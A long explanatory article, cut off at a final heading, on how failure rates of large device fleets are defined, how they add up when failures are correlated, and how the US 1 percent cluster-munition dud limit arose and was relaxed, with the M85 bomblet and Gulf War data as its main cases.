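# Acceptable failure rates for large fleets of cheap autonomous devices

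## What counts as a failure?

An acceptable failure rate is the largest share of a group of devices that a buyer, a regulator or a treaty allows to go wrong. A single device with a 1 percent failure rate will very probably work, but releasing thousands or millions of them produces a predictable number of failures, and somebody has to deal with each one. This problem affects satellites, driverless cars, small armed drones and AI software agents. The fullest record comes from an older technology, the cluster munition. Armies have fired these weapons in very large numbers since the Second World War, and test crews and mine-clearance teams have counted what did not explode.

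A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters many small explosive devices, known as submunitions or bomblets. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) puts the load at a few dozen to hundreds of bomblets. It explains that militaries value the design because one weapon can hit many targets across an area, which lets a small force take on a larger one. A dud is a bomblet that has not exploded as intended and remains a hazard. The same report cites a Red Cross estimate that 9 to 27 million unexploded bomblets remained in Laos alone after the fighting of the 1960s and 1970s.

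### One bomblet from release to impact

The M85, a bomblet made by the state-owned Israel Military Industries (IMI), has the best documented record of its kind. It weighs just under 300 grams, and 49 of them fit into one artillery shell of the type Israel fired into South Lebanon in 2006. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes how it works. Before firing, the gun crew sets a timer in the nose of the shell. About 400 to 600 metres above the ground, a small charge pushes the bomblets out of the back, and the shell's spin throws them apart.

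Until now, safety catches have kept the bomblet's fuze, its trigger mechanism, from working so that soldiers can store and carry the ammunition. Spin and air drag now release the catches. Once the parts of the fuze have moved into line, the bomblet is armed, and hitting the ground should set it off. If it doesn't, a self-destruct mechanism should explode the bomblet a few seconds later. The steps depend on each other, and King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can stop the sequence before either the impact trigger or the self-destruct mechanism is ready.

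The M85 bomblet is autonomous only in the loose sense that, after people choose when and where to release it, its behaviour depends only on its mechanism and its surroundings. It does not look for a target. Germany's *German Understanding of Cluster Munitions* (2006), a paper for United Nations arms talks, lists the lack of "an autonomous target detection capability" among the characteristics of these weapons. Once the M85 is released, nobody can correct, stop or recall it, and it sends no message if it fails.

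### Above and below the line

The failure rate, or dud rate, is the number of devices that fail divided by the number released, under stated conditions. Both numbers depend on decisions about what to count, and these decisions can change the rate by a factor of two.

King and colleagues concluded that four shells carrying 196 bomblets had landed in a valley near the Lebanese village of Bafliyah, where their clearance team found 49 duds, a failure rate of 25 percent. Three of the shells had either hit the ground closed or opened very low. They left 43 duds among 147 bomblets, or 29.3 percent. The fourth opened normally and left 6 duds among 49, or 12.2 percent. King and colleagues used only the 12.2 percent because they wanted to measure the reliability of the bomblet itself, apart from any failure of its container. They also point out that the other 43 duds were just as dangerous to the people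 living there.

The denominator can be uncertain too. Israel had not released its firing records, so the researchers estimated the number of shells from debris. At a site near Aytarun they counted 19 duds from at most four shells, a failure rate of at least 9.6 percent. They thought three shells more likely, which would make the rate nearly 13 percent. The count included a dud that had already exploded and killed a goat, but not three more that Lebanese soldiers reported clearing, because the researchers could not confirm where those had been.

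A crew on a test range knows exactly how many bomblets it has fired, but it must still decide what counts as a failure. A device can fail to act, or it can act at the wrong moment or against the wrong thing. Failures also differ in whether they leave a lasting hazard. With bomblets, failing to act and leaving a hazard nearly always go together, which is probably why the dud became the standard unit of failure.

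The dud rate misses most cases in which a device acts wrongly. In Norwegian test firings, one or two bomblets from a shell typically exploded in mid-air, and in one extreme case ten did. These bomblets leave no duds, but they have not done their job, and their fragments may have damaged neighbouring bomblets. Each shell carried 49 bomblets, so one or two is 2 to 4 percent of the load, while about 1.1 percent of the M85s that Norway fired in its main 2006 trial were duds. If mid-air explosions were as common as the description suggests, the dud rate left out the more frequent malfunction. At the Bafliyah site, one shell opened only about ten metres up, and its bomblets landed in a circle three metres across. Most of them exploded, so they count as successes in a tally of duds, even though they landed too close together to cover a wide area.

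Soldiers, manufacturers and civilians get different failure counts from the same event. *Munitions System Reliability* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, states that "Reliability means different things to different groups". A soldier wants the weapon to have the intended effect on the target and to leave the ground clear enough for friendly troops to cross. Other groups care most about what the weapon does to civilians and may not care how well it works in combat. The board defined reliability broadly enough for both, as the expectation that a munition will "perform its intended function over successive trials", at the desired time and place and with the desired effect. It expressed this as successful uses divided by total uses.

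To get the reliability for a whole campaign, the board multiplied the reliabilities of the aircraft or gun, the container and the munition inside. For example, if the gun is perfect, 95 percent of containers open correctly and 99 percent of bomblets work, the combined figure is about 94 percent. The commander has to plan with that figure, even though the bomblet's maker can truthfully quote 99 percent. The board also compared striking the wrong target with a fuze malfunction, since the effect on the mission may be much the same. By that standard, failures include bombs that explode correctly but hit the wrong target because of a faulty sensor or bad coordinates.

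Manufacturers mostly see how their products perform in tests. In a lot acceptance test, a crew fires a sample from a production batch to decide whether to accept the whole batch. The board considered the results accurate for the time and conditions of the test. It also found that fuze makers had no direct contact with field commands and no access to a central database of combat performance. It said that outsiders' counts after wars generally rested on "unscientific methodologies". That was a fair criticism of many such counts in 2005, though the board conceded that the Pentagon had no systematic count of its own.

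The denominator of a failure rate matters little to civilians. The board warned that a few duds in a populated area can create the impression of a reliability problem whatever the true rate, while large numbers in empty country go unnoticed. This is statistically correct, but the danger to a family with six duds in its olive grove does not depend on how many other bomblets worked. Size also matters. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) points out that a child can easily pick up a small bomblet from the surface but not a large buried shell.

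These differences explain some, but far from all, of the gap in published figures. According to the Congressional Research Service, some manufacturers claim failure rates of 2 to 5 percent, while clearance specialists have frequently reported 10 to 30 percent.

### The dispute over "hazardous duds"

The sharpest disagreement over counting concerns the M85. IMI claimed a dud rate below 1 percent, Ynetnews reported. In a February 2007 letter to an Australian Senate inquiry, which King and colleagues quote, the company gave a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent. The second figure covers only armed duds, those whose fuzes completed the arming sequence but did not fire. It leaves out bomblets whose sequence stopped partway, though these also lie on the ground with their explosive inside. Treating the two figures as the same measure would make the M85 seem more than ten times as reliable as the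 first figure suggests.

In an invented example from King and colleagues, a crew fires 5,000 bomblets and finds 350 duds, a failure rate of 7 percent. If 35 of the duds are armed, the "hazardous dud rate" is only 0.7 percent, because it excludes the 315 unarmed duds. Germany used a similar measure in 2007, when it proposed an international rule against cluster munitions with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1 percent or more. If only one dud in ten is armed, a weapon that leaves 10 percent of its bomblets unexploded is exactly at that limit.

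In its letter, IMI compared its 0.06 percent figure with rates of 20 to 40 percent that it attributed to United Nations reports on older American bomblets. King and colleagues object that the American figures were evidently for all duds, so the comparison mixed two measures. Campaigners have also used the term "hazardous duds" loosely. Human Rights Watch (2006) warned that a volley of six American M26 rockets, with 3,864 bomblets and a reported failure rate of 5 to 23 percent, could leave more than 800 "hazardous duds". That total requires a failure rate near the top of that range and assumes that every dud is hazardous.

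One engineering argument for counting armed and unarmed duds separately is that a fuze that stops in its safe position has done part of what its designers wanted. The Defense Science Board noted that a munition that never detonates might be perfectly safe to handle, while efforts to make one explode under all conditions can make it more dangerous to store and load. IMI maintained that the M85 had a safety mechanism that "prevents inadvertent arming of duds by manual means". If so, an unarmed dud would still need clearing, but somebody who disturbed it would be in much less danger, provided that the arming sequence did not resume.

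The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment tested whether unarmed duds from a 2006 trial would explode when disturbed. The trial had left 104 M85 duds, 95 of them unarmed, and 41 unarmed duds of a second type, the DM1383. The researchers expected no explosions. They ran the unarmed duds in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. Of the 93 M85 duds tested, 18 (19.4 percent) detonated, as did 14 of the 40 DM1383 duds (35 percent).

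With only 93 M85 duds, the true share could lie anywhere between roughly 12 and 29 percent, and half an hour in a cement mixer is harsh treatment. A gentler test gives IMI's position some support. When the researchers dropped unarmed duds up to three times from 12 metres onto a steel floor, 2.4 percent of the M85s and 6.3 percent of the DM1383s detonated. Most unarmed duds therefore survive a hard knock, and armed and unarmed duds may well differ in how easily they explode. But the results show that unarmed duds cannot be classed as "non-hazardous". Counting only armed duds in the 2006 trial would have given 9 dangerous M85s, and the mixers then set off 18 of the unarmed ones. Norwegian People's Aid, which published the findings, campaigns against cluster munitions, so it matters that the laboratory had expected the opposite result.

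Even if unarmed duds were harmless, the armed-only figure would have another weakness, because the proportion of duds that are armed is not fixed for a given bomblet. In the Norwegian trial it was 9 out of 104. Among the duds from normally opened shells that King and colleagues examined in South Lebanon, it was about half, giving what they call a "hazardous dud rate" of around 5 percent, 83 times IMI's figure. The overall failure rate was about nine times higher in Lebanon than in the Norwegian trial (around 10 percent compared with 1.1 percent), while the armed-only rate was about fifty times higher (5 percent compared with 0.1 percent). The Lebanese estimate comes from a small number of sites, so the exact multiple means little, but on this evidence the armed-only rate is a worse guide than the overall rate to what a weapon will leave behind in a war.

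IMI's broader case was better received in Australia. The company told the Senate inquiry that new bomblets with extremely low failure rates were legitimate weapons, and that the proposed ban should distinguish between types. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, which sets out the committee's main findings, records campaign groups' doubts about whether the new mechanisms would work as promised. The committee still judged the bill's definition of cluster munitions too broad and thought it took too little account of technical advances. The narrower claim about hazardous duds was less well received. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading*, states widely agreed during the 2008 negotiations on a cluster munitions treaty that the term "dangerous dud rate" was misleading, though some continued to use it. Counting every dud is the safer convention. A manufacturer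 with good evidence that some duds are less sensitive can publish that as a second figure next to the total.

Other industries measure failure rates in different units. Aviation engineers usually count failures per flight hour, developers of driverless cars count crashes per mile, satellite operators count the share of launched satellites that fail, and testers of AI agents count failures per task. These units don't define which events count as failures. A satellite that loses contact in a crowded orbit, a car that stops safely at the roadside and an agent that deletes the wrong files could each count as one failure, although they cause very different amounts of harm.

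## How do small failure rates add up across a fleet?

Once people agree on what counts as a failure, they can calculate the expected number of failures as N × p, where N is the number of devices and p is the probability that each one fails. This is the average over many repetitions, so it need not be a whole number.

A device that fails with probability p works with probability 1 − p. If failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes no other more or less likely, the chance that all N devices work is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one fails is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

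GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), a review of the 1991 Gulf War by the audit agency of the US Congress, lists one type of American 155-millimetre artillery shell used in the war as carrying 88 bomblets. If 1 percent of bomblets fail, each shell leaves an average of 0.88 duds. The probability that all 88 work is 0.99^88, or about 0.41, so there is about a 59 percent chance of at least one dud. After six shells, the chance that the ground has no duds is about half a percent.

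The army's rocket launcher usually fired 12 rockets at a time, each with 644 bomblets, for a total of 7,728. A 1 percent failure rate would leave about 77 duds. With this many bomblets, at least one dud is practically certain, so only the expected number is informative. GAO used the failure rates from the army's acceptance tests, which ranged from 2 to 23 percent, and calculated between 154 and 1,777 duds per launcher load.

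King and colleagues extended the calculation to whole wars. Armies used about 20 million bomblets in the 1991 Gulf War, so a 1 percent failure rate would have left about 200,000 duds. An estimated four million bomblets were used in South Lebanon in 2006, and the same rate would have left about 40,000 duds. The Lebanese estimate is based on Israeli press reports of how much the army had fired. The centre that coordinated clearance there considered 25 percent a realistic failure rate, which would mean about a million duds.

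Investigators can also use the formula to check a failure rate against the number of duds found. At another site in South Lebanon, King and colleagues found at least 20 M85 duds in a square 50 metres across. At a 1 percent failure rate, 20 duds would require 2,000 bomblets, or about 40 shells landing on the same spot. That many shells would have left obvious traces, so the researchers concluded that the true rate was considerably higher.

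### Reliability in series

The gun, the container and the bomblet must all work in turn, so the Defense Science Board multiplies their reliabilities. It puts typical reliabilities for conventional munitions at 95 to 99 percent. If each stage is 99 percent reliable, all three work about 97 percent of the time. If each is 95 percent reliable, the total is about 86 percent, and about one attempt in seven fails. Making the bomblet perfect while the other two stay at 95 percent raises the total only to about 90 percent.

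This product measures success against the target, so it does not give the number of duds. To count duds, one needs to know what happens to the bomblets after each kind of earlier failure. In the three shells that did not open properly at Bafliyah, about 29 percent of the bomblets were duds. Suppose one shell in 20 fails this way and 1 percent of the bomblets from the other 19 are duds. The overall dud rate is then 0.95 × 1 percent plus 0.05 × 29 percent, or about 2.4 percent. The faulty shells, 5 percent of the total, produce about 60 percent of the duds.

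Three shells are too few to establish the 29 percent figure, so this is only an illustration. But it shows a weakness in the earlier formula for the chance of at least one failure, which assumes that failures are independent. In the example, duds occur in clusters because most shells leave one dud or none, while the occasional faulty shell leaves about 14.

### Failures that happen together

Statisticians describe this clumping with a correlation, ρ (rho). One device's failure gives no information about another's when ρ is 0, and either all the devices fail or none do when it is 1.

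To see what correlation does to the total, give each device a score of 1 if it fails and 0 if it works. The number of failures is the sum of the scores. Its mean is Np whatever the correlation, because averages always add. The spread around the mean behaves differently. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. A single score has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the sum consists of N such terms, plus a term of ρp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different devices:

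Variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

In a fleet of 10,000 devices with a failure rate of 1 percent, the expected number of failures is 100. If the devices fail independently, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the total will nearly always lie between 70 and 130. If the correlation between any two devices' failures is ρ = 0.01, the variance is about 101 times as large. The mean is still 100, but the standard deviation rises to about 100.

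A correlation as small as ρ = 0.01 has this effect because 10,000 devices form almost 50 million pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, by Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, gives p + (1 − p)ρ as the probability that another device fails once one has failed. In this example that is 1.99 percent, about twice the original 1 percent.

Adding more devices does not remove the uncertainty caused by correlated failures. A million independent devices would have 10,000 expected failures and a standard deviation of about 100, so an operator could predict the total to within a few percent. With ρ = 0.01 between every pair of devices, the standard deviation would be about 9,950. Negative correlation, where one failure makes others less likely, would narrow the spread, but very little of it is possible in a large fleet. *Sums of Possibly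 Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) proves that ρ cannot be lower than −1/(N − 1) when all pairs are equally correlated, which for 10,000 devices is about −0.0001.

The variance does not fully describe the risk either. The table compares three invented fleets of 10,000 devices, all with about 100 expected failures.

| How failures arise | Standard deviation | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
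| Each device fails independently with probability 1 percent | About 10 | Nearly always 70 to 130 failures |
| The whole fleet comes from one batch, which is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0 or 2 percent | About 100 | Either no failures or about 200 |
| Each device fails with probability 0.99 percent, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one fault disables them all | About 100 | Nearly always about 99 failures, and very rarely 10,000 |

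All three fleets have an average failure rate of 1 percent, but suppose a repair or clearance service can handle only 150 failures. The first fleet will almost never exceed that number, while the second will exceed it half the time. The third will look just like the first for as long as most operators are likely to watch it, and then it will fail completely.

Correlation can make a fleet look safer if the measure is the chance of at least one failure. For the 88-bomblet shell, a correlation of 0.01 between bomblets lowers that chance from 59 to about 47 percent, under a standard model in which the failure rate varies from shell to shell. The expected number of duds per shell is still 0.88, since more shells leave no duds but those that leave any tend to leave more.

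The number of devices that share a cause of failure also matters, because a fault confined to one container mostly averages out over a war, while a fault in the design does not. In the earlier example with faulty shells, the correlation between bomblets in the same shell is about 0.16, which is high. But if the shells fail independently, 1,000 of them will leave about 1,200 duds with a standard deviation of only about 100. If the same correlation linked every bomblet in all 1,000 shells, the standard deviation would be about 3,000.

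### Shared parts and shared conditions

The American rockets of 1991 had causes of failure that affected far more than one container. GAO found that most production lots held about 3,000 rockets, or roughly two million bomblets, all made under the same conditions. A lot of that size would leave about 39,000 duds at a 2 percent failure rate and about 444,000 at 23 percent. The 23 percent rate came from rockets that testers had cooled to −25°F (about −32°C), so part of the difference reflects temperature rather than manufacture. But cold weather is also a shared cause, since it affects every rocket a unit fires on a cold day.

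These bomblets also shared a design fault. A screw had to come loose before the bomblet could arm, and it loosened clockwise, while the rocket spun counterclockwise. The bomblet's ribbon had to shake the screw free as the bomblet tumbled for a second or so after release. If it didn't, the bomblet began to rotate in the rocket's direction, which could tighten the screw again. Test staff concluded that about half of the duds they analysed had failed because the screw was not fully loose. The army estimated that reversing the screw's thread would cut the failure rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points, or about 190 duds per launcher load. Less than 1 percent of the rockets were going to get the new screw, because production was nearly over.

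Banks have a similar problem with loans, since a recession can cause many borrowers to default at once. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) treats each default as the combined result of a borrower's own circumstances and one factor that affects everybody. The expected number of defaults is the same as for independent borrowers, but very high and very low totals are both more likely, so a low total is weaker evidence of a low default rate. At 90 percent confidence, one default among 1,000 borrowers is compatible with a default rate of up to 0.39 percent if the borrowers are independent, but up to 1.94 percent if their dependence is in the middle of the range in international banking rules. The same caution applies to a fleet that has had few failures under one set of conditions.

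The nuclear industry calls these events common-cause failures, in which one fault or condition makes several components fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 report, *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, warns that analysts who neglect such dependencies may underestimate risk. The report mainly covers safety equipment that operators install in duplicate. Suppose a plant has ten pumps and each fails with probability 1 percent. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10^20. If one pump failure in a hundred comes from a cause that disables all ten, the chance is about 1 in 10,000.

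The regulator also does not accept a common defence from plant operators, that the duplicates of a failed component were safe from the same fault because they worked when tested afterwards. The underlying cause may be poor maintenance or bad management, which affects all of them. By the same logic, if one device in ten fails, the nine that still work do not show that the cause was limited to that device.

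Devices in a large fleet are usually cheap because they share parts and software. Thousands of units may have the same battery, sensor and supplier, and they often run identical software, so one error can be present in all of them. Nobody knows ρ, the correlation between failures, precisely, least of all for a fault that has not yet occurred. An operator can still list the parts that all units share and ask, for each part, what would happen if it failed in every unit on the same day.

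### From failures to harm

Two fleets with the same number of failures can do very different amounts of harm. For duds that stay in place, yearly injuries roughly equal the product of four numbers: the number of duds, how many times a year people disturb each one, the chance that a disturbance sets it off, and the average number of people hurt when it does. Multiplying the result by the number of years before clearance gives a rough total.

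If somebody disturbs each of the 77 duds from one launcher load once in 50 years on average, and one disturbance in ten causes an explosion that injures one person, the expected number of injuries is 77 × 1/50 × 1/10, or about 0.15 a year. The total is about 0.15 if clearance takes one year and about three if it takes 20. These inputs are invented, but whatever the real values, leaving duds in the ground ten times as long, or having ten times as many people cross the land, can cancel a tenfold improvement in the failure rate.

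How long duds stay dangerous depends on money and politics as well as engineering. MAG (2026), a charity that clears mines, notes that cluster munitions remain deadly for decades after a conflict. Laos, where the bombing ended in the 1970s, still recorded new casualties in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports that a US foreign aid freeze in February 2025 disrupted clearance, notably in Southeast Asia, and that the end of further grants reduced capacity in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan. According to MAG, teams still cleared more contaminated land worldwide in 2025 than in any earlier year, but that does little for people in regions where clearance has stopped.

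Clearance can also miss duds. King and colleagues report that a woman in the Lebanese village of Aynata was killed in April 2007 when she disturbed a buried M85 dud while gardening. Teams had already removed at least 17 M85 duds from the surface of that garden and neighbouring gardens and olive groves.

How often people encounter duds depends on where the duds lie and how people behave. Children made up 42 percent of cluster munition casualties in 2024, and they often mistake bomblets for toys or come across them on the way to school (UN News, 2025). Trained soldiers make mistakes too. In the 1991 Gulf War, bomblets from their own side killed at least 25 American soldiers, according to GAO, and the army attributed 16 of those deaths to improper handling. In one medical company, at least 11 members collected duds as souvenirs despite repeated warnings, and an officer told others that the duds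 were harmless. Some of the duds later exploded, killing two people and injuring seven.

A dud can do harm without exploding, and casualty counts don't include that harm. In 1991, some American units stopped advancing because they feared unexploded bomblets. Near Aytarun, the owners of two sites that King and colleagues surveyed had not been able to use their land since the war.

Failure rates do not include the harm done by devices that work as designed. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 946 of them in attacks and 117 by remnants, so even a perfect fuze would not have prevented most of these casualties. For 2024, the Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), an annual survey by campaigners against the weapons, recorded 257 casualties from attacks and 57 from remnants. Remnants therefore accounted for 18 percent of recorded casualties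 in 2024 and 11 percent in 2025. These shares depend heavily on which wars are being fought, and duds from current attacks will go on causing casualties for years.

### Does a lower rate mean fewer failures?

The total number of duds is the number of targets attacked, times the bomblets used per target, times the failure rate. A better fuze lowers only the failure rate. If an army uses more bomblets because the fuze is better, some of the benefit disappears. If the rate falls from 5 to 1 percent, the army would have to use five times as many bomblets to leave as many duds as before.

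The Defense Science Board explains that American targeting experts include known failure rates when they estimate the damage an attack may do to civilians. A lower rate can therefore make more attacks look acceptable. King and colleagues report that British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed the M85 bomblet failed 0.74 percent of the time. At that rate, about 760 of the 102,802 bomblets that British artillery fired would have been duds. A planner who assumed 5 percent would have expected more than 5,000, and might have chosen another weapon for some of the targets.

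In 1991, however, high dud rates did little to restrain American commanders, so lower ones would probably not have encouraged more use. GAO found that army guidance did not require commanders to consider how duds would affect their own troops. It told them to choose weapons mainly by their effect on the target and by the terrain. The rocket's designers had expected a defensive war in Europe, in which American soldiers would not have to cross the ground they had bombarded. After the war, the army began to teach artillery officers about dud rates, which made changes in the rate more likely to affect their choices.

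This evidence shows how a lower dud rate could increase use, but not by how much. Increased use seems unlikely to cancel out the whole reduction in duds, because ammunition is expensive and armies have other reasons to limit what they fire. A partial offset is more plausible. If use doubled after the rate fell from 5 to 1 percent, there would still be 60 percent fewer duds. But slightly more than twice as many bomblets would explode as intended, which would increase the risk to civilians near the targets.

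An army can also reduce the number of duds by firing fewer, more accurate rounds. The Defense Science Board pointed out that a guided weapon needs fewer rounds per target and scatters its duds over a smaller area, even if its failure rate is unchanged. In its example, a shell with a guidance fuze costing about $3,000 might take the place of about 20 shells that have ordinary fuzes at $220 each. If each shell carried 88 bomblets with a failure rate of 3 percent, the expected number of duds per target would fall from about 53 to fewer than three. Achieving the same reduction by improving the fuze alone would require a failure rate of 0.15 percent.

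The board suggested that the Pentagon consider whether a weapon was guided when judging if it complied with the department's reliability policy. This makes sense if the aim is to leave fewer duds, because guided weapons can be fired in smaller numbers, which a limit on the failure rate alone doesn't take into account. The board also cautioned that some future battles might require large numbers of unguided weapons.

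Guidance can also encourage wider use. The board described how, within a few years, air forces went from needing ten or more flights per target to attacking ten or more targets per flight. If a weapon needs one-twentieth as many bomblets per target but its accuracy leads commanders to attack ten times as many targets, the number of duds falls only by half.

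## Where did the 1 percent limit come from, and did it hold?

Before the American army limited duds to 1 percent, its limit was 5 percent. When it went to war with Iraq in 1991, it required at least 95 percent of the bomblets in its artillery shells to explode on impact. For the bomblets in its rockets, a 5 percent dud rate was only a goal. GAO examined both weapons in 1993, after American bomblets had killed at least 25 American service members. Its findings allow a comparison between a limit the army enforced and one it did not.

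### Shells, rockets and the 5 percent limit

The army generally rejected any lot of shells whose dud rate exceeded 5 percent in its acceptance test. The purchasing command could waive the rule but had done so for only 4 of the 1,649 lots produced, and none of the four exceeded the limit by more than 2 percent. GAO estimated from a sample of 87 test records that the average dud rate was between 2 and 2.8 percent for 155-millimetre shells and between 2.3 and 3.3 percent for the larger 8-inch shells.

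The army had no such power over rockets. The project manager told GAO that the army could not reject finished rockets for having too many duds, because the government had supplied the bomblets to the company that assembled the rockets. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the army had 133 lots of rockets in stock, and more than half had shown dud rates above the 5 percent goal in their acceptance tests. That year it held back four lots with especially high dud rates at normal temperatures, up to 25 percent. The lots it sent to the Gulf or kept in stock still had dud rates of 2 to 23 percent.

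GAO blamed the wide range on the lack of a firm requirement. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because testers heated or cooled some rockets before firing them and tested the shells only at mild temperatures. The rocket's bomblets also had the badly designed arming screw. But half the rocket lots produced from 1984 to 1989 missed the goal, and nobody began to investigate until December 1989. A binding limit would have forced the army to find out about the screw much sooner or stop accepting rockets.

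The delay makes more sense given that the designers had planned for a defensive war in Europe. Officials told GAO that during the rocket's design and early production, nobody had considered the safety of troops entering the target area. If only Soviet soldiers were going to cross the ground, the army would lose only the bomblet when one failed to explode, though this reasoning also left out the Europeans who would have had to live there afterwards.

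After the Gulf War, the army did set a threshold for withdrawing rockets, but a much looser one. From March 1992, the project manager suspended any lot with a dud rate above 10 percent at normal temperatures, 12 percent when heated or 14 percent when cooled. The deputy project manager explained that higher rates would point to a production problem. The army had chosen these numbers to find badly made lots, not to decide how many duds soldiers or civilians could safely live with.

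By November 1992, the army had suspended 10 of 168 lots, worth about $134 million. Nearly half of the remaining lots, worth about $1.5 billion, still exceeded the 5 percent goal, but a production engineer told GAO that, because of the cost, the army had no plans to suspend any more.

An army officer responsible for artillery doctrine defended the use of the weapons, saying that they had destroyed enemy targets quickly and so kept combat deaths down, though he acknowledged that ignoring duds had increased the danger to American troops. He may have been right that the benefit outweighed the danger, but the army could not show it because it had not recorded how many rounds of each type it fired or how many bomblets failed. GAO therefore had to estimate the number of duds in the Gulf from the acceptance tests.

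### 2001: a limit for future weapons

In January 2001, Secretary of Defense William Cohen replaced the 5 percent figure for bomblet dud rates with a requirement of less than 1 percent. His policy, described in Human Rights Watch's *Time to Take Stock* (2005), applied to bomblets that reached full-rate production in fiscal year 2005 or later, unless they received a waiver. It exempted bomblets that the armed forces had already bought. In an October 2004 report to Congress, the Pentagon said it wanted to reduce dud rates and deliver the weapons more accurately, and it acknowledged the danger that duds posed to civilians.

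The exemption covered nearly all the bomblets the United States had. The same report to Congress listed 728.5 million bomblets, of which 30,990, or about one in 23,500, had a self-destruct device. The Pentagon expected to have 480 million of the old bomblets left in 2011. It planned to discard them at the end of their service life, whatever their dud rates.

The Pentagon told Congress that most of these bomblets failed 2 to 6 percent of the time, based on acceptance tests and later checks of the stockpile. Human Rights Watch compared these figures with earlier ones and with a count by United Nations clearance teams in Kosovo. The table also shows the number of duds each rate would produce if the armed forces fired the whole stock.

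| Weapon | Bomblets in stock | Pentagon's 2004 rate | Other rate | Expected duds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155-millimetre shells | 402 million | 3 percent | 14 percent (army study, 2000) | 12 million or 56 million |
| M26 rockets | 282 million | 5 percent | 16 to 23 percent (earlier study) | 14 million or 45 to 65 million |
| CBU-87 aircraft bombs | 20 million | 4 to 6 percent | 7 percent (clearance in Kosovo) | About 1 million or 1.4 million |

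The shells and rockets together would produce about 26 million duds or more than 100 million, depending on which estimate is used. Human Rights Watch could not find out why the army's estimate for the shells had fallen from 14 to 3 percent in four years. The lower estimate is close to what GAO had found in the acceptance tests, so the 2000 study may have measured older shells or harsher conditions.

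Improving the old bomblets would have been expensive. For 2005, the army requested $42.2 million to fit self-destruct devices to 820,800 of them, or about $51 each, and received $17.9 million. Its request for 2006 worked out to between $13 and $27 each. At these prices, converting every bomblet in the 155-millimetre shells would have cost between about $5 billion and $21 billion. Scrapping the stock without a replacement was also unattractive because, according to the Pentagon, shells and rockets with bomblets made up more than 80 percent of the army's fire support.

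The 1 percent limit was also hard to meet with new designs. The army was then buying a guided rocket to replace the M26, and the rocket's new bomblet still had a 2.5 percent dud rate without a self-destruct device.

Human Rights Watch now opposes any use of cluster munitions, but in 2005 it accepted the 1 percent limit. It recommended that the United States stop using bomblets with a higher dud rate and destroy or convert those it already had. It also wanted to keep all unguided bomblets out of populated areas, because a lower dud rate does not protect people who are there during the attack.

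### 2008: a deadline without waivers

Robert Gates, a later secretary of defense, extended the limit to the old stocks. According to the Congressional Research Service, his June 2008 policy required any cluster munition that American forces used after 2018 to leave less than 1 percent of its bomblets unexploded, and nobody could waive this requirement. Through 2018, a senior regional commander had to approve the use of weapons that did not meet it.

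The policy came three weeks after more than 100 countries agreed on a treaty banning most cluster munitions. The United States had stayed out of the talks, and Stephen Mull, a State Department official, said in May 2008 that it preferred "to pursue technological fixes" that would make the weapons harmless after a conflict. In his memo, Gates called cluster munitions "legitimate weapons with clear military utility" but recognised a need to reduce harm to civilians and infrastructure. Malenic, reporting for the trade publication Defense Daily, noted that fewer duds would also protect friendly troops moving through a bombarded area, where duds had been a problem for the army in 1991.

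On paper, this was much stricter than Cohen's policy because it applied to use as well as production and limited what remained on the battlefield. But the armed forces had no system for counting duds after an attack, as the Defense Science Board had pointed out in 2005. So evidence of compliance would still have to come from test ranges, where bomblets usually fail less often than in war.

Congress soon applied the same 1 percent limit to exports. Basmaci and Chappell explain in *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* that American law restricts the export of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent and requires a promise that the recipient will not use them against civilians. Congress has renewed the restriction in the annual defence budget since 2009. The president can override it in exceptional circumstances.

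### 2017: the deadline goes

On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the limit on use was to take effect, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan removed the deadline. Commanders could keep using the old weapons in extreme situations to meet immediate needs. The armed forces would withdraw them only when they had enough replacements, and Shanahan set no date for that.

The 1 percent limit survived for new purchases, but as one of two options. The Pentagon may buy a cluster munition that meets the limit or one that has "advanced features to minimize the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". A weapon with a dud rate above 1 percent can qualify if, for example, its duds reliably become inert. Israel Military Industries argued similarly that only the M85's "hazardous" duds should count.

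Shanahan argued that cluster munitions were effective against massed troops, moving targets and targets whose exact position was unknown, and that they might do less unintended damage than ordinary explosives alone. He added that potential enemies had developed weapons to keep American forces at a distance, and wrote in the memo that the United States must not lose its "qualitative and quantitative competitive advantage" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions*, 2017). He and Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, also argued that the country needed the existing stocks in case of war with North Korea.

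Ryan Boone, an analyst at a Washington defence think tank, supported the change. In the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, he called it a stop-gap that gave the army time to develop compliant weapons. Without it, he said, the United States would have had a "self-imposed capability gap".

He was right that there would have been a gap, but the Pentagon had had ten years to close it. Shanahan admitted in his memo that several years of budgets had "under-invested in replacement systems". According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, Washington last budgeted money to produce new cluster munitions in 2007, the year before Gates set the deadline. The limit on use depended on replacements that nobody had adequately funded, and once the deadline was close, the lack of them became the main reason for abandoning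 it.

The new policy required the armed forces to budget for replacements from 2019. But it weakened the incentive to finish replacing the old weapons, since a service that failed to do so could keep them.

### Why 1 percent?

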